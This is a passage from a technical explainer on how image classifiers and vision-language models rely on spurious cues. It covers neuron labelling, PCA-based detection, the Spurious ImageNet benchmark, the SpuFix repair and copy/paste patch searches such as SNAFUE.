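The rankings also provide a quick way to repair a model. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layers of five models, using the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the average gap to below 5 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images did not close the gap. Retraining on images the model had misclassified narrowed it only slightly and lowered overall accuracy much more, perhaps because many of those images had wrong labels.

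### Cues that have no location

Heatmaps work best for features that occupy one part of an image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss non-spatial cues such as gender or race. A worker can't tell from a heatmap over a face whether the neuron responds to skin colour, age or expression.

Comparing the images that activate a neuron most and least can help to label it. Wang and colleagues trained a new final layer on a robust ImageNet network to classify hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Some of the important neurons responded to faces instead of hair. The people in the images that activated these neurons most all appeared to be of one race, and those in the images that activated them least of another. The researchers concluded that a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on people with brown skin and blond hair.

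This comparison is suggestive, but skin colour may vary with lighting or make-up in the few images a person inspects. Testing the explanation would require photographs in which only skin colour changes, or at least measuring accuracy for each combination of skin and hair colour.

### Using one model's neurons to judge another

The deployed classifier may not use the robust network's spurious features, so Barlow treats the neurons as descriptions of the data, not of the classifier. Testing the deployed classifier with noise or ranked images can then rule out features it doesn't use.

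It is harder to find features that the deployed classifier uses but the robust network does not. Wang and colleagues think this rarely matters, because models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. The correlation between two models' gaps across classes averaged 0.69. But all these gaps concern features found in the robust network, so they don't measure how many of the classifier's features that network lacks. Some classes may also have low-scoring images that are hard for every model for unrelated reasons, which would raise the correlation.

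*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that finds which patches of an image most affect a transformer's prediction, then checks whether they lie outside a box drawn around the object. The paper reports that how a transformer is trained significantly affects how much it relies on patches outside the box, and that for some classes, different models all rely on them heavily.

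The robust network may be unusually dependent on spurious features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed a linear model with separate core and spurious inputs. They showed that adversarial training makes the model rely more on the spurious inputs when the size of each adversarial change is measured by ordinary distance, as it was for the robust ResNet-50 in these studies. Results on ImageNet are consistent with this. Adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets in the corrected noise test from 0.44 to 0.38, and adversarially trained networks also did poorly in the ranking test.

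Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because they are looking for spurious features and can confirm them on other models. The robust network's neurons are also easier to interpret. Elimadi attributes this to reduced superposition, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives that explanation indirect support. In that paper's experiments, sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features reconstructed a network's activations more accurately the more robust the network was. Even in a robust network, a spurious feature may be spread over several neurons and be missed by anyone who inspects them one at a time.

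### From neurons to automatic searches

Since 2025, researchers have tried to do without human labelling. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the earlier studies, also stopped using the neurons. They point out that the labelled neurons had revealed no spurious feature for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes.

For each class, the researchers ask GPT-4 for 32 cues (objects or backgrounds that often appear with it) and filter out unsuitable ones. An object detector finds the images in which each remaining cue is most and least evident. They then ask a vision-language model whether the class is present and select the cue that most affects its answers. The table shows how often three models answered "yes" on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

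| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

For LLaVA and "bird", the strongest cue was a feeder, and a feeder alone could make the model report a bird. Choosing the strongest of many cues on the same images makes the differences look somewhat larger than they are. Hosseini and colleagues still found them larger than a random baseline, but they warn against using the figures to rank models. Warning a model about the cue didn't close the gap. Simple classifiers trained only on an image encoder's output had similar gaps, so the problem doesn't come from the language model alone.

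This approach covers more classes than labelled neurons, but it can test only cues that GPT-4 suggests and an object detector can find. Its filters remove cues such as sunlight. Singla and Feizi had turned to neurons partly because people who guess at a model's weaknesses can miss the cues it uses, and a language model can miss them too.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) returns to the classifier's own features but still needs no human labels. It traces how concepts inside a vision transformer support each class, then checks how often each concept appears with that class in images from three datasets. It counts a concept as spurious if the model relies on it for a class but the two rarely appear together. Examples include "freight car" and "hummingbird". This definition is narrower than Singla and Feizi's, because water appears with so many drakes that it might not count as spurious.

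*SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models. The features it finds predict which images a model ranks in the top 5 percent for a query, with an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For "person" in a collection of emotional images, the top features included "smiling", "young girl" and "white shirt".

The human labels are still useful for checking such automatic methods. For example, *LINE* compares its descriptions of a robust ResNet-50's neurons with the features in *Salient ImageNet*, for three classes with mostly core features and three with heavily spurious ones.

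## Finding spurious directions with principal component analysis

Singla and Feizi's labels list no spurious feature for "hummingbird", although their robust network uses feeders as evidence of the bird. Neuhaus and colleagues found this flaw by studying directions in the feature space instead of single neurons. For each class, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main ways a dataset varies. They then confirmed their findings with ordinary photographs that show the spurious feature but no member of the class.

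### Splitting a class score into components

For a class k, the contributions of all m features in an image x form a list:

c(x) = (w_k1 z_1, …, w_km z_m)

Its entries add up to the logit, apart from the constant b_k. Neuhaus and colleagues compute this list for every training image of the class and average the lists to get c̄. PCA then looks at the differences c(x) − c̄. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions v_1, …, v_m are the eigenvectors of the matrix

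C = Σ_x (c(x) − c̄)(c(x) − c̄)ᵀ

Each direction has length 1, and together they reproduce any difference exactly:

c(x) − c̄ = Σ_l ⟨c(x) − c̄, v_l⟩ v_l

Here, ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product. Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into an equation for the logit. If s_l is the sum of the entries of v_l, then

α_l(x) = s_l ⟨c(x) − c̄, v_l⟩

logit_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + (sum of the entries of c̄) + b_k

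The last two terms are the same for every image, so α_l(x) is how much component l adds to the class score of image x, compared with the average training image of the class. PCA can return either v_l or −v_l, but α_l(x) is the same in both cases because reversing v_l changes the sign of both s_l and the dot product.

### Why variation reveals what averages miss

In the invented classifier from the first section, a hummingbird in flight has contributions of (4, 0, 0) from beak, feeder and stripes, and one at a feeder has (4, 4.5, 0). If 15 of every 100 training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, the average contribution is 4 for the beak and only 0.675 for the feeder. In a network with 2,048 features, that low average could easily keep the feeder out of the top five.

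But the beak contributes the same amount to every photograph, so all the variation comes from the feeder, and the first component points along the feeder direction. The component's α is 3.825 for a bird at a feeder and −0.675 for a bird in flight. Adding the constant of 4.675 gives the same logits as before, 8.5 and 4.0. If the network spread its response to feeders over ten neurons, each would have an even lower average, but PCA would still combine them into one component because their activations rise and fall together.

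The real case is similar. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the hummingbird photographs in ImageNet and found a feeder in 15 percent of them and part of a feeder in another 15 percent. A separate component picked up each group.

Unlike a ranking by average contribution, which can miss infrequent cues, PCA can miss cues that barely vary across a class. If every training photograph showed a feeder equally clearly, the feeder's contribution would be constant, so PCA would miss it, while a ranking by average contribution would put it first. Real cues differ in size and visibility, so PCA would miss few of them completely, but it is best at finding cues that occur in only part of a class.

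### Screening a thousand classes

The researchers used a robust ResNet-50 with 2,048 components per class. The variance falls quickly from one component to the next, so they kept only the 128 with the highest variance. For each, they made a feature visualisation by changing a plain grey image, within a fixed limit, to maximise α_l. They then kept the ten components whose visualisations the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class.

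The optimisation aims to increase one component and ignores the class probability. If it produces a picture of a feeder that the network classifies as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the class. The optimisation starts from a grey image because a photograph might already contain a bird, but starting from grey works only with a robust network.

For each of a class's ten components, a machine-learning researcher then looked at the visualisation, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps for all six pictures. A component counted as spurious if the visualisation mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained it, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted it instead of the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person rejected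 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Because the second person checked only the marked components, we don't know how many spurious ones the researcher overlooked.

### Two kinds of harm

People also use context to recognise things, so Neuhaus and colleagues don't treat every spurious feature as a serious fault. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make the classifier predict a class when no member of that class is in the picture, and they describe two ways this happens.

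In a "spurious class extension", the classifier assigns a class to images that show only the cue. For example, it labels graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". Test accuracy may not reveal this, so a developer might notice it only after deployment.

A "spurious shared feature" is a cue that appears with two classes, but more often with one of them in the training data. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains. ImageNet has more training images of jets with fireboats than with fountains, so the network labels many fountains as "fireboat". Spurious shared features do cause errors on ordinary photographs of an ImageNet class.

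The hummingbird feeder causes both. Pictures of feeders without birds receive the label "hummingbird", which is a class extension. Bees also visit these feeders, parts of which imitate flowers. When the researchers collected photographs of bees on feeders, the robust network and three standard ones classified them as hummingbirds. The networks could have answered correctly, since "bee" is an ImageNet class, but the feeder affected the prediction more than the bee did, as in the invented example.

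### Photographs that show only the cue

To find such photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million images in OpenImages, a public collection, by their α for the suspected component. They examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image if three standard networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also assigned it to the class but it showed no member of the class. This left 77 images for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car". Many of the hummingbird images showed red flowers because OpenImages has few images of hummingbird feeders, so they searched Flickr for more.

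This is stronger evidence than adding noise to a background gives, because every prediction of the class is wrong by definition and nobody has altered the image. Editing a photograph can create problems of its own, such as a hole in the shape of the object that was cut out. When Hosseini and colleagues deleted the image patches that contained an object, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3 percent of COCO images with a strong cue, compared with 13.5 percent of natural images that had a strong cue but had never contained the object. They think the altered images were harder because they were unlike the training data.

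The photographs show that real images can cause these errors and that several networks make them, which suggests that the errors come from the training data. Because the researchers selected images that the networks got wrong, the photographs don't show how often the networks mistake a feeder for a hummingbird.

### The Spurious ImageNet dataset

To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their spurious features, one for each of 100 classes, and collected 75 photographs of each feature. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature and not the class. This time, only two of the four networks had to predict the class.

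The score for a class is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a randomly chosen photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 means the classifier always ranks the real object higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust network scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually assigned a higher flagpole probability to a photograph of a US flag without a pole than to a test photograph from the class.

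The table gives average scores over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. The last column shows the effect of SpuFix, the researchers' repair.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
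| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-G | Other large datasets, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

More training data helped, probably in part because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it therefore penalizes a network for confusing a flag with a flagpole. Further training on the standard ImageNet classes removed some of this benefit, lowering the score of the ViT-B in the table from 0.931 to 0.917. Even after training on the larger dataset, classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery" remained difficult, and some scores were as low as 0.5. Transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

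A classifier can also score high and still make many errors, because the score depends only on how the images rank. If a classifier gave every real quill a probability of 0.9 and every page of handwriting a probability of 0.6, its score would be a perfect 1, yet it would label every page "quill". Similarly, the ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets scored 0.93 for "quill" but still gave that label to more than 70 percent of the photographs of handwriting.

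"Puck" was worse, with a score of 0.69 and every cue photograph misclassified. The puck in a photograph of ice hockey is often tiny or invisible, and Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that the network had never learned to recognise it. Fatima et al. (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found more broadly that most of the models they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre of the image.

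Using four networks to select the photographs puts those networks at a disadvantage, especially the robust one, whose components also ranked the images. A harder test is also possible. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) trained an image generator to produce pictures of the cues. For every class it tested except "flagpole", these pictures fooled classifiers more often than the real photographs did.

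*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) looked at cases like the bee on a feeder, using generated pictures that clearly show one ImageNet class beside an object that doesn't belong to any ImageNet class. The added object made models predict an absent class significantly more often, and even ViT-L/16, a large transformer, was strongly affected. Accuracy was about normal on generated pictures without the added objects, so their artificial style doesn't explain the errors.

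### Removing a component's contribution

Because the logit is a sum of components, a developer can subtract a spurious one without retraining the network. If S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, SpuFix changes the score to

new logit_k(x) = logit_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

In the invented example, the bee on a feeder scored 3.75 for "hummingbird" and 3.6 for "bee". Subtracting the feeder component's contribution of 3.825 lowers the hummingbird score to −0.075, so the classifier correctly answers "bee". The hummingbird score for an empty feeder falls from 4.5 to 0.675, which is still slightly above its bee score of 0.6. The repair removes only what the feeder adds beyond its average contribution, and that average remains in the constant.

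To repair a different classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its contributions that best follows the robust network's component. If c̃(x) is the other classifier's list of contributions and c̃_mean is its average over the class, this direction is

b = Σ_x α_l(x) (c̃(x) − c̃_mean), rescaled to length 1

Training images that strongly display the cue therefore have the most influence on b. This requires no further labeling. When a class has several spurious components, the matched directions may overlap, so an extra step prevents the repair from subtracting the same contribution twice.

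On the robust network, SpuFix raised the average score from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The score for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points, partly because the network had classified some photographs correctly only by using the cue. For example, cropping had removed the beam from some test images of "balance beam".

This test was somewhat circular because the researchers had used the same α values to choose the photographs and to repair the network. They therefore collected 30 new photographs without using any network: ten of bird feeders, ten of buildings and canals (the cue for "gondola") and ten of US flags. The original network assigned 21 of the 30 to the class associated with the cue, and the repaired network assigned 7. The sample is small, but it shows that the repair also works on independently chosen photographs.

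The gains on stronger models were much smaller. SpuFix closed 36 percent of the gap between the robust network's score and a perfect 1, but only 7 percent for EVA-G. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the transfer between models. However, the transfer worked well on Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50, whose score rose from 0.651 to 0.764. Strong models may therefore gain less because they represent the cues differently from robust ones. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model, which is reasonable because it barely changes most models' accuracy, but it leaves most of a strong model's reliance on spurious cues in place.

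Subtracting one direction at the last layer may not be enough to remove a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while later ones lose the core feature. SpuFix can subtract the contribution of hockey players from the score for "puck", but it can't teach the network to detect the puck itself.

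A network may also encode the same evidence in several features. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the part of an image that activated a feature weakened the evidence for the predicted aircraft more than blurring a random part did. Suppressing the feature itself had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction.

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) proposes a different repair, which trains a copy of the model to recognise the cue as its own class, identifies the weights responsible, and edits those weights in the original. Unlike SpuFix, this method requires images labelled with the cue. Removing a cue is also harder than removing an ordinary class, because a cue's features may overlap more with those of the class it accompanies.

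### Single neurons or directions?

Singla and Feizi's project eventually found about twice as many spurious features as Neuhaus and colleagues did, but the totals are not directly comparable because the two groups were looking for different things.

| | Neuron labels | Class-wise PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single neuron | Combination of neurons |
| Ranking | Average contribution | Variance, then class probability of the visualisation |
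| Inspected per class | 5 | 10 |
| Target | Any spurious feature | Harmful ones |
| Decision | Majority of five online workers | Agreement of two labellers |

For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the neuron labels contain no spurious feature. This comparison favours PCA, because Neuhaus and colleagues built the dataset from features they found themselves. They acknowledged this bias and, for a fairer comparison, computed the top five components on Singla and Feizi's network and compared them with its top five neurons.

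The neurons overlapped much more than the PCA components. Each neuron or component has five top training images, so five of them can have up to 50 matching pairs of images. The highest count for any class was 28 for neurons and 10 for PCA. For "badger", three neurons had the same five images. For "groom", four neurons responded to nearly the same thing, yet the workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core. Separate PCA components for "groom" responded to brides, ceiling lights and trees. The components are more varied because PCA forces each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

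So a person who inspects only five items per class sees more of what the network uses by looking at directions. But the measurements are of variety, and Neuhaus and colleagues decided themselves which extra components were spurious. A fuller test would have had the same independent workers judge both sets. The right-angle rule also has a drawback, because two cues that usually occur together may end up in one component.

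*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of dividing up CLIP's embeddings. It gave each unit the best-fitting name from a long list, then counted the different names. PCA produced fewer than 500 different names, while a sparse autoencoder produced 5,363. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because PCA can't produce more components than the layer has dimensions, whereas the autoencoder had 30,000 features. The PCA also covered all classes together, so it might have missed subgroups that a separate analysis of each class would find.

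### The same cues in vision-language models

Dreyer and colleagues also tested CLIP on 50 of the cues from Neuhaus and colleagues, along with others they had found. CLIP distinguished real members of a class from these cues better with written labels than with a linear classifier trained on its embeddings. This fits the finding that further training on ImageNet lowers a model's score. A layer trained on ImageNet can learn from its photographs that feeders accompany hummingbirds, while the weights that come from the word "hummingbird" don't depend on those photographs. But written labels did worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text inside images.

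CLIP may still have learned other shortcuts from its own training data. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* points out that tests built from the mistakes of ImageNet models may not reveal these shortcuts, and introduces a set of animal photographs chosen to expose the ones CLIP relies on.

General vision-language models also respond to the cues. Hosseini and colleagues ran their automatic search for the strongest cue on the same 100 classes. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, wrongly reported the object in 18.8 percent of images with the cue and 1.9 percent of images without it. GPT-4o-mini did so in 5.2 and 0.2 percent, respectively.

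They also tried to correct three models by changing the instructions. The table gives the share of cue images from Spurious ImageNet in which each model wrongly reported the object.

| Model | Ordinary question | Told to avoid misleading backgrounds | Asked to describe the image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 16.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11.0% | 15.1% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 12.5% | 24.6% | 5.6% |

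Telling the models to avoid misleading backgrounds made them report more objects that weren't there. Asking for a description first reduced these errors, but two of the models then missed more objects. On a separate set of photographs in which the object appeared without its usual cue, LLaVA's recognition rate fell from 85.2 to 72.0 percent and Qwen2-VL's from 91.9 to 82.3 percent.

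## Searching for natural images that activate the wrong class's features

Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for cues that trigger the wrong class, but such a search can find only what somebody has photographed. Suppose a classifier mistakes a bee for a fly whenever there is a traffic light beside it. If no test photograph shows a bee beside a traffic light, a classifier without this flaw could match the flawed one's answer on every test image. The two would have the same accuracy, and sorting or grouping their errors would not distinguish them. Adding photographs helps only slowly because there are so many combinations. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, but its validation set has only 50,000 images.

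A network's weights, however, apply to every input, including combinations that nobody has photographed. Researchers can therefore use the classifier to work out which combinations might fool it, then make images of those combinations and test them.

### Optimising inside an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, began by making artificial patches that turn one class into another. An optimiser that can change every pixel separately tends to produce noisy patterns that people can't describe. The researchers instead changed the activations inside BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, so that the patches would contain recognisable shapes and colours. They looked for the change δ that would

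minimise over δ: average over x, t, l of [loss(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target class) + R]

C is the classifier, a ResNet-50. A is the image made by pasting the generated patch into photograph x at location l, after a transformation t such as resizing. The loss is low when the classifier gives the target class a high probability, and R penalises fine, noisy patterns. The optimiser doesn't control x, t or l, so the patch has to work on many photographs of, for example, bees, wherever it is pasted.

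Some patches still worked after printing. Casper and colleagues selected the best ten of 100, printed them and photographed each one next to nine everyday objects. The classifier gave the target class an average probability of 31 percent. Patches that depended on exact pixel values would probably have failed this test.

The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, suggesting that it mistakes a bee with colourful balls for a fly. But a patch might also work because of some detail that people overlook. To rule this out, the researchers looked for a natural object that had coloured circles and little else in common with the patch. They chose a traffic light. Before they pasted it beside a bee, the network gave "bee" a probability of 55 percent, and afterwards it gave "fly" a probability of 97 percent.

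People had to choose the two classes, study the patches and find suitable objects, trying up to ten natural images for each pair of classes. The published examples are the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object most increased the probability of the target class. They show that the weakness exists, but not how often pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee makes the classifier label it a fly.

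These patches depend on the starting class as well as the target, unlike an ordinary feature visualisation. For example, the patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies. This can matter when two classes share most of their features. For Indian and African elephants, Casper and colleagues found no evidence that feature visualisation could suggest a useful object to paste.

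### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) removed the human steps in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE, starts from a source class, such as "bee", and a target class, such as "fly", and works as follows:

1. It trains 30 synthetic patches to turn the source class into the target class and keeps the ten most effective.
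2. It runs these ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, a ResNet-18, and records the activations of the penultimate layer.
3. It keeps the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. It excludes images for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely classes.
4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most increase the target's probability.

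The similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors. Carter and colleagues also used this measure to make their atlases. Suppose a synthetic patch makes the invented classifier from the first section label bees as hummingbirds, and the patch has activations of (1, 3, 0) for beak, feeder and stripes. A red bucket that also activates the feeder feature, with activations (0, 2, 0), has a similarity of 0.95 to the patch. A hummingbird in flight, with activations (2, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.32. The bucket is therefore the better candidate, although it is unrelated to hummingbirds.

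Before the comparison, SNAFUE multiplies each feature j of the synthetic patches by a weight:

w_j = max(0, 1 − s_j / μ_j)

Here, μ_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of feature j's activation across the ten patches. A feature that all the patches activate about equally keeps most of its weight, since it is more likely to explain why they work.

Comparing activations first saves a lot of computation. Pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs would require testing 13.3 million images for every pair of classes, whereas SNAFUE tests 15,000. The natural images also need to go through the classifier only once, because their activations can be reused for every pair.

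### How often the natural patches worked

The researchers first tested whether SNAFUE could reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from Carter and colleagues' activation atlases, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from Casper and colleagues. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes. Most of the patches resembled the earlier discoveries, but some showed new features. Carter and colleagues had studied a different network, InceptionV1, so at least some of these pairs of classes are vulnerable in more than one network.

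The researchers then ran two larger searches. In the first, they paired each ImageNet class with the five classes the network most confused it with. In the second, they tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related objects, such as streetcars and traffic lights. They chose these classes because a vision system that misses a pedestrian could cause an accident. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs that received the target label with the patch, minus the share that received it without it.

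| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

If only the best patch for each similar pair counts, 963 of 5,000, or 19.3 percent, worked at least half the time.

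As a control for the similar classes, the researchers cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4 percent worked at least half the time, so even a piece of the real target usually failed to make the network predict that class. SNAFUE's patches succeeded about two-thirds as often as these controls, which means that some unrelated objects were nearly as effective as the target itself at producing the target's label.

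The control also makes the 6.9 percent less impressive as an attack, because pasting in part of the target is simpler and works more often. But pasting in part of the target doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier, since "carton" is a reasonable answer for a photograph that contains both an envelope and a piece of a carton. SNAFUE's patches are useful because most of them should not count as evidence for the target class.

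The control doesn't measure how much searching the feature space helps. Keeping the best ten of 300 images would produce some successes even if the 300 were random, especially between classes that the network already confuses. Screening 300 random natural images would have provided the missing comparison.

Some of the successful patches also show something very close to the target class. To make the classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter in step 3. The number of real weaknesses is therefore smaller than the number of successful patches.

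For clothing and traffic objects, the synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, but the natural ones rarely did. The network is vulnerable to some patterns, but either few natural images contain enough of them or SNAFUE failed to find those images. The method can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of images, and it may overlook one that is there. Training more synthetic patches made little difference, probably because they were redundant. Several may exploit the same weakness and leave others undiscovered.

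A person still has to work out what the ten final patches have in common. The researchers tried to automate this step too, using one model to caption the images and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This method worked for patches showing cats or children, but it found no common theme in a set of images with parallel lines. People would also struggle with some sets. The patches that changed the classifier's label from redbone to vizsla, another breed of dog, shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these could have been responsible.

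### Flaws in the data and flaws in the representation

Using SNAFUE, researchers found that pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. They attribute these errors to bias in the dataset. Cats sit in boxes and young children ride tricycles, so a network trained on photographs of these scenes would have learned a real correlation.

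Other patches had no such connection with the target. Black-and-white birds made the network predict "killer whale", parallel lines made it predict "spatula", and red or orange cars made it predict "fiddler crab". The researchers blame these errors on the network's representation, which presumably treats each pair as equivalent. The two kinds of patches differ in the same way as the noodles and the baseball in the activation atlas.

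The explanations are plausible, but they are based mainly on how the pictures look. Counting the cats in the training photographs of cartons and envelopes would test the first explanation. For the second, a researcher could run the bird photographs through several networks trained on the same data, as Mu and Andreas did with their igloo example. But if all the networks made the mistake, the cause could still be either the data or a visual similarity that most networks rely on.

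### Are pasted images a realistic test?

SNAFUE's patches cover about 15 percent of the photograph and have straight edges. They can appear anywhere, including on top of the object, and their size and lighting needn't match the scene. A training set of ordinary photographs contains few such collages, so the classifier might do better on a photograph of a bee actually sitting on a traffic light.

However, strange images do occur outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues note that people have pasted smaller pictures into pornographic images to evade filters. Objects also block each other or turn up in unusual places. A pasted image is good evidence that a classifier responds wrongly to a feature, but it doesn't show how often this will cause errors in use.

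Another option is to use the generator only to decide what to look for, then search for real photographs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) did this for vision-language models in *DASH*. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and optimised its input so that a vision-language model would report a chosen object in the resulting image but a separate object detector would not. They then searched ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for similar pictures that caused the same error.

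Across 380 objects and three models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups. For example, PaliGemma, one of the models, falsely detected a leopard in photographs of beads. Searches that started from optimised images found more than twice as many errors for PaliGemma as searches that started from a language model's written suggestions. The researchers checked ten images for each object. The object was present in 5.2 percent of them and 7.8 percent were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real.

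These are whole photographs, so pasting can't explain the mistakes. But the original limitation applies again, because this method can find only combinations already in the collection, however large it is.

### Editing one feature at a time

Diffusion models can also edit an existing image according to written instructions. Researchers can use them to create a new combination without pasting a rectangle into the image, then compare the classifier's predictions before and after the edit.

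In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) tested driving and rover models this way. They started from a rule, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane. They took 100 images in which the model obeyed the rule and had a diffusion model edit each one ten times, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the other vehicle's colour. A vision-language model then described how the images that caused failures differed from the originals, and its descriptions determined what to test next. This led the researchers to teal, a colour they had not listed in advance.

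The table gives failure rates for two rules. The second is that a car in the leftmost lane, away from an intersection, must not steer left.

| Rule | Change | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate | Vehicle ahead is green | 39.7% |
| Don't accelerate | Vehicle ahead is a truck | 10.5% |
| Don't accelerate | Vehicle ahead is a green truck | 25.5% |
| Don't steer left | Lighting | 29.1% |
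| Don't steer left | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| Don't steer left | Both lighting and pole | 51.3% |

Mozumder and colleagues' results are good evidence that single features matter, but weak evidence that the features interact. They conclude that combined changes make the model more vulnerable. But if lighting and poles caused failures independently, 48 percent of tests with both changes would fail, which is close to the observed 51.3 percent. A green truck also caused fewer failures than a green vehicle in general.

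Such tests depend on the editor changing only what it should. Automatic checks found that 93.4 percent of the edited images still showed the situation covered by the rule, but this doesn't guarantee that everything else stayed the same. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) gives an example where changing the weather from cloudy to sunny also changed the positions and colours of the cars. If a detector then missed a car, the sunshine might not be the cause. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by confining changes to the most relevant regions, but it builds its classifier into the diffusion model instead of testing an existing one.

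Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, edit the caption instead of the image. They start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and ask a language model for additions, such as a pond in the background. A diffusion model makes a picture from each new caption, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The method keeps the caption whose picture is hardest for a ResNet-50, then makes another addition to it. The average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers fell from 77.0 percent after one addition to 49.5 percent after two and 24.0 percent after three.

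The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain this, because accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent on generated pictures without additions. But some of the apparent errors may not be errors. People checked 699 pictures and found that 79 had passed the detector without showing the object. Choosing the hardest picture in each round probably favours such cases, since a classifier will do badly on a picture labelled "dragonfly" that doesn't contain one. Six classifiers agreed most often on hot-air balloons as the hardest addition. "Balloon" is an ImageNet class, so the classifiers may sometimes have been correctly naming the balloon instead of the intended object.

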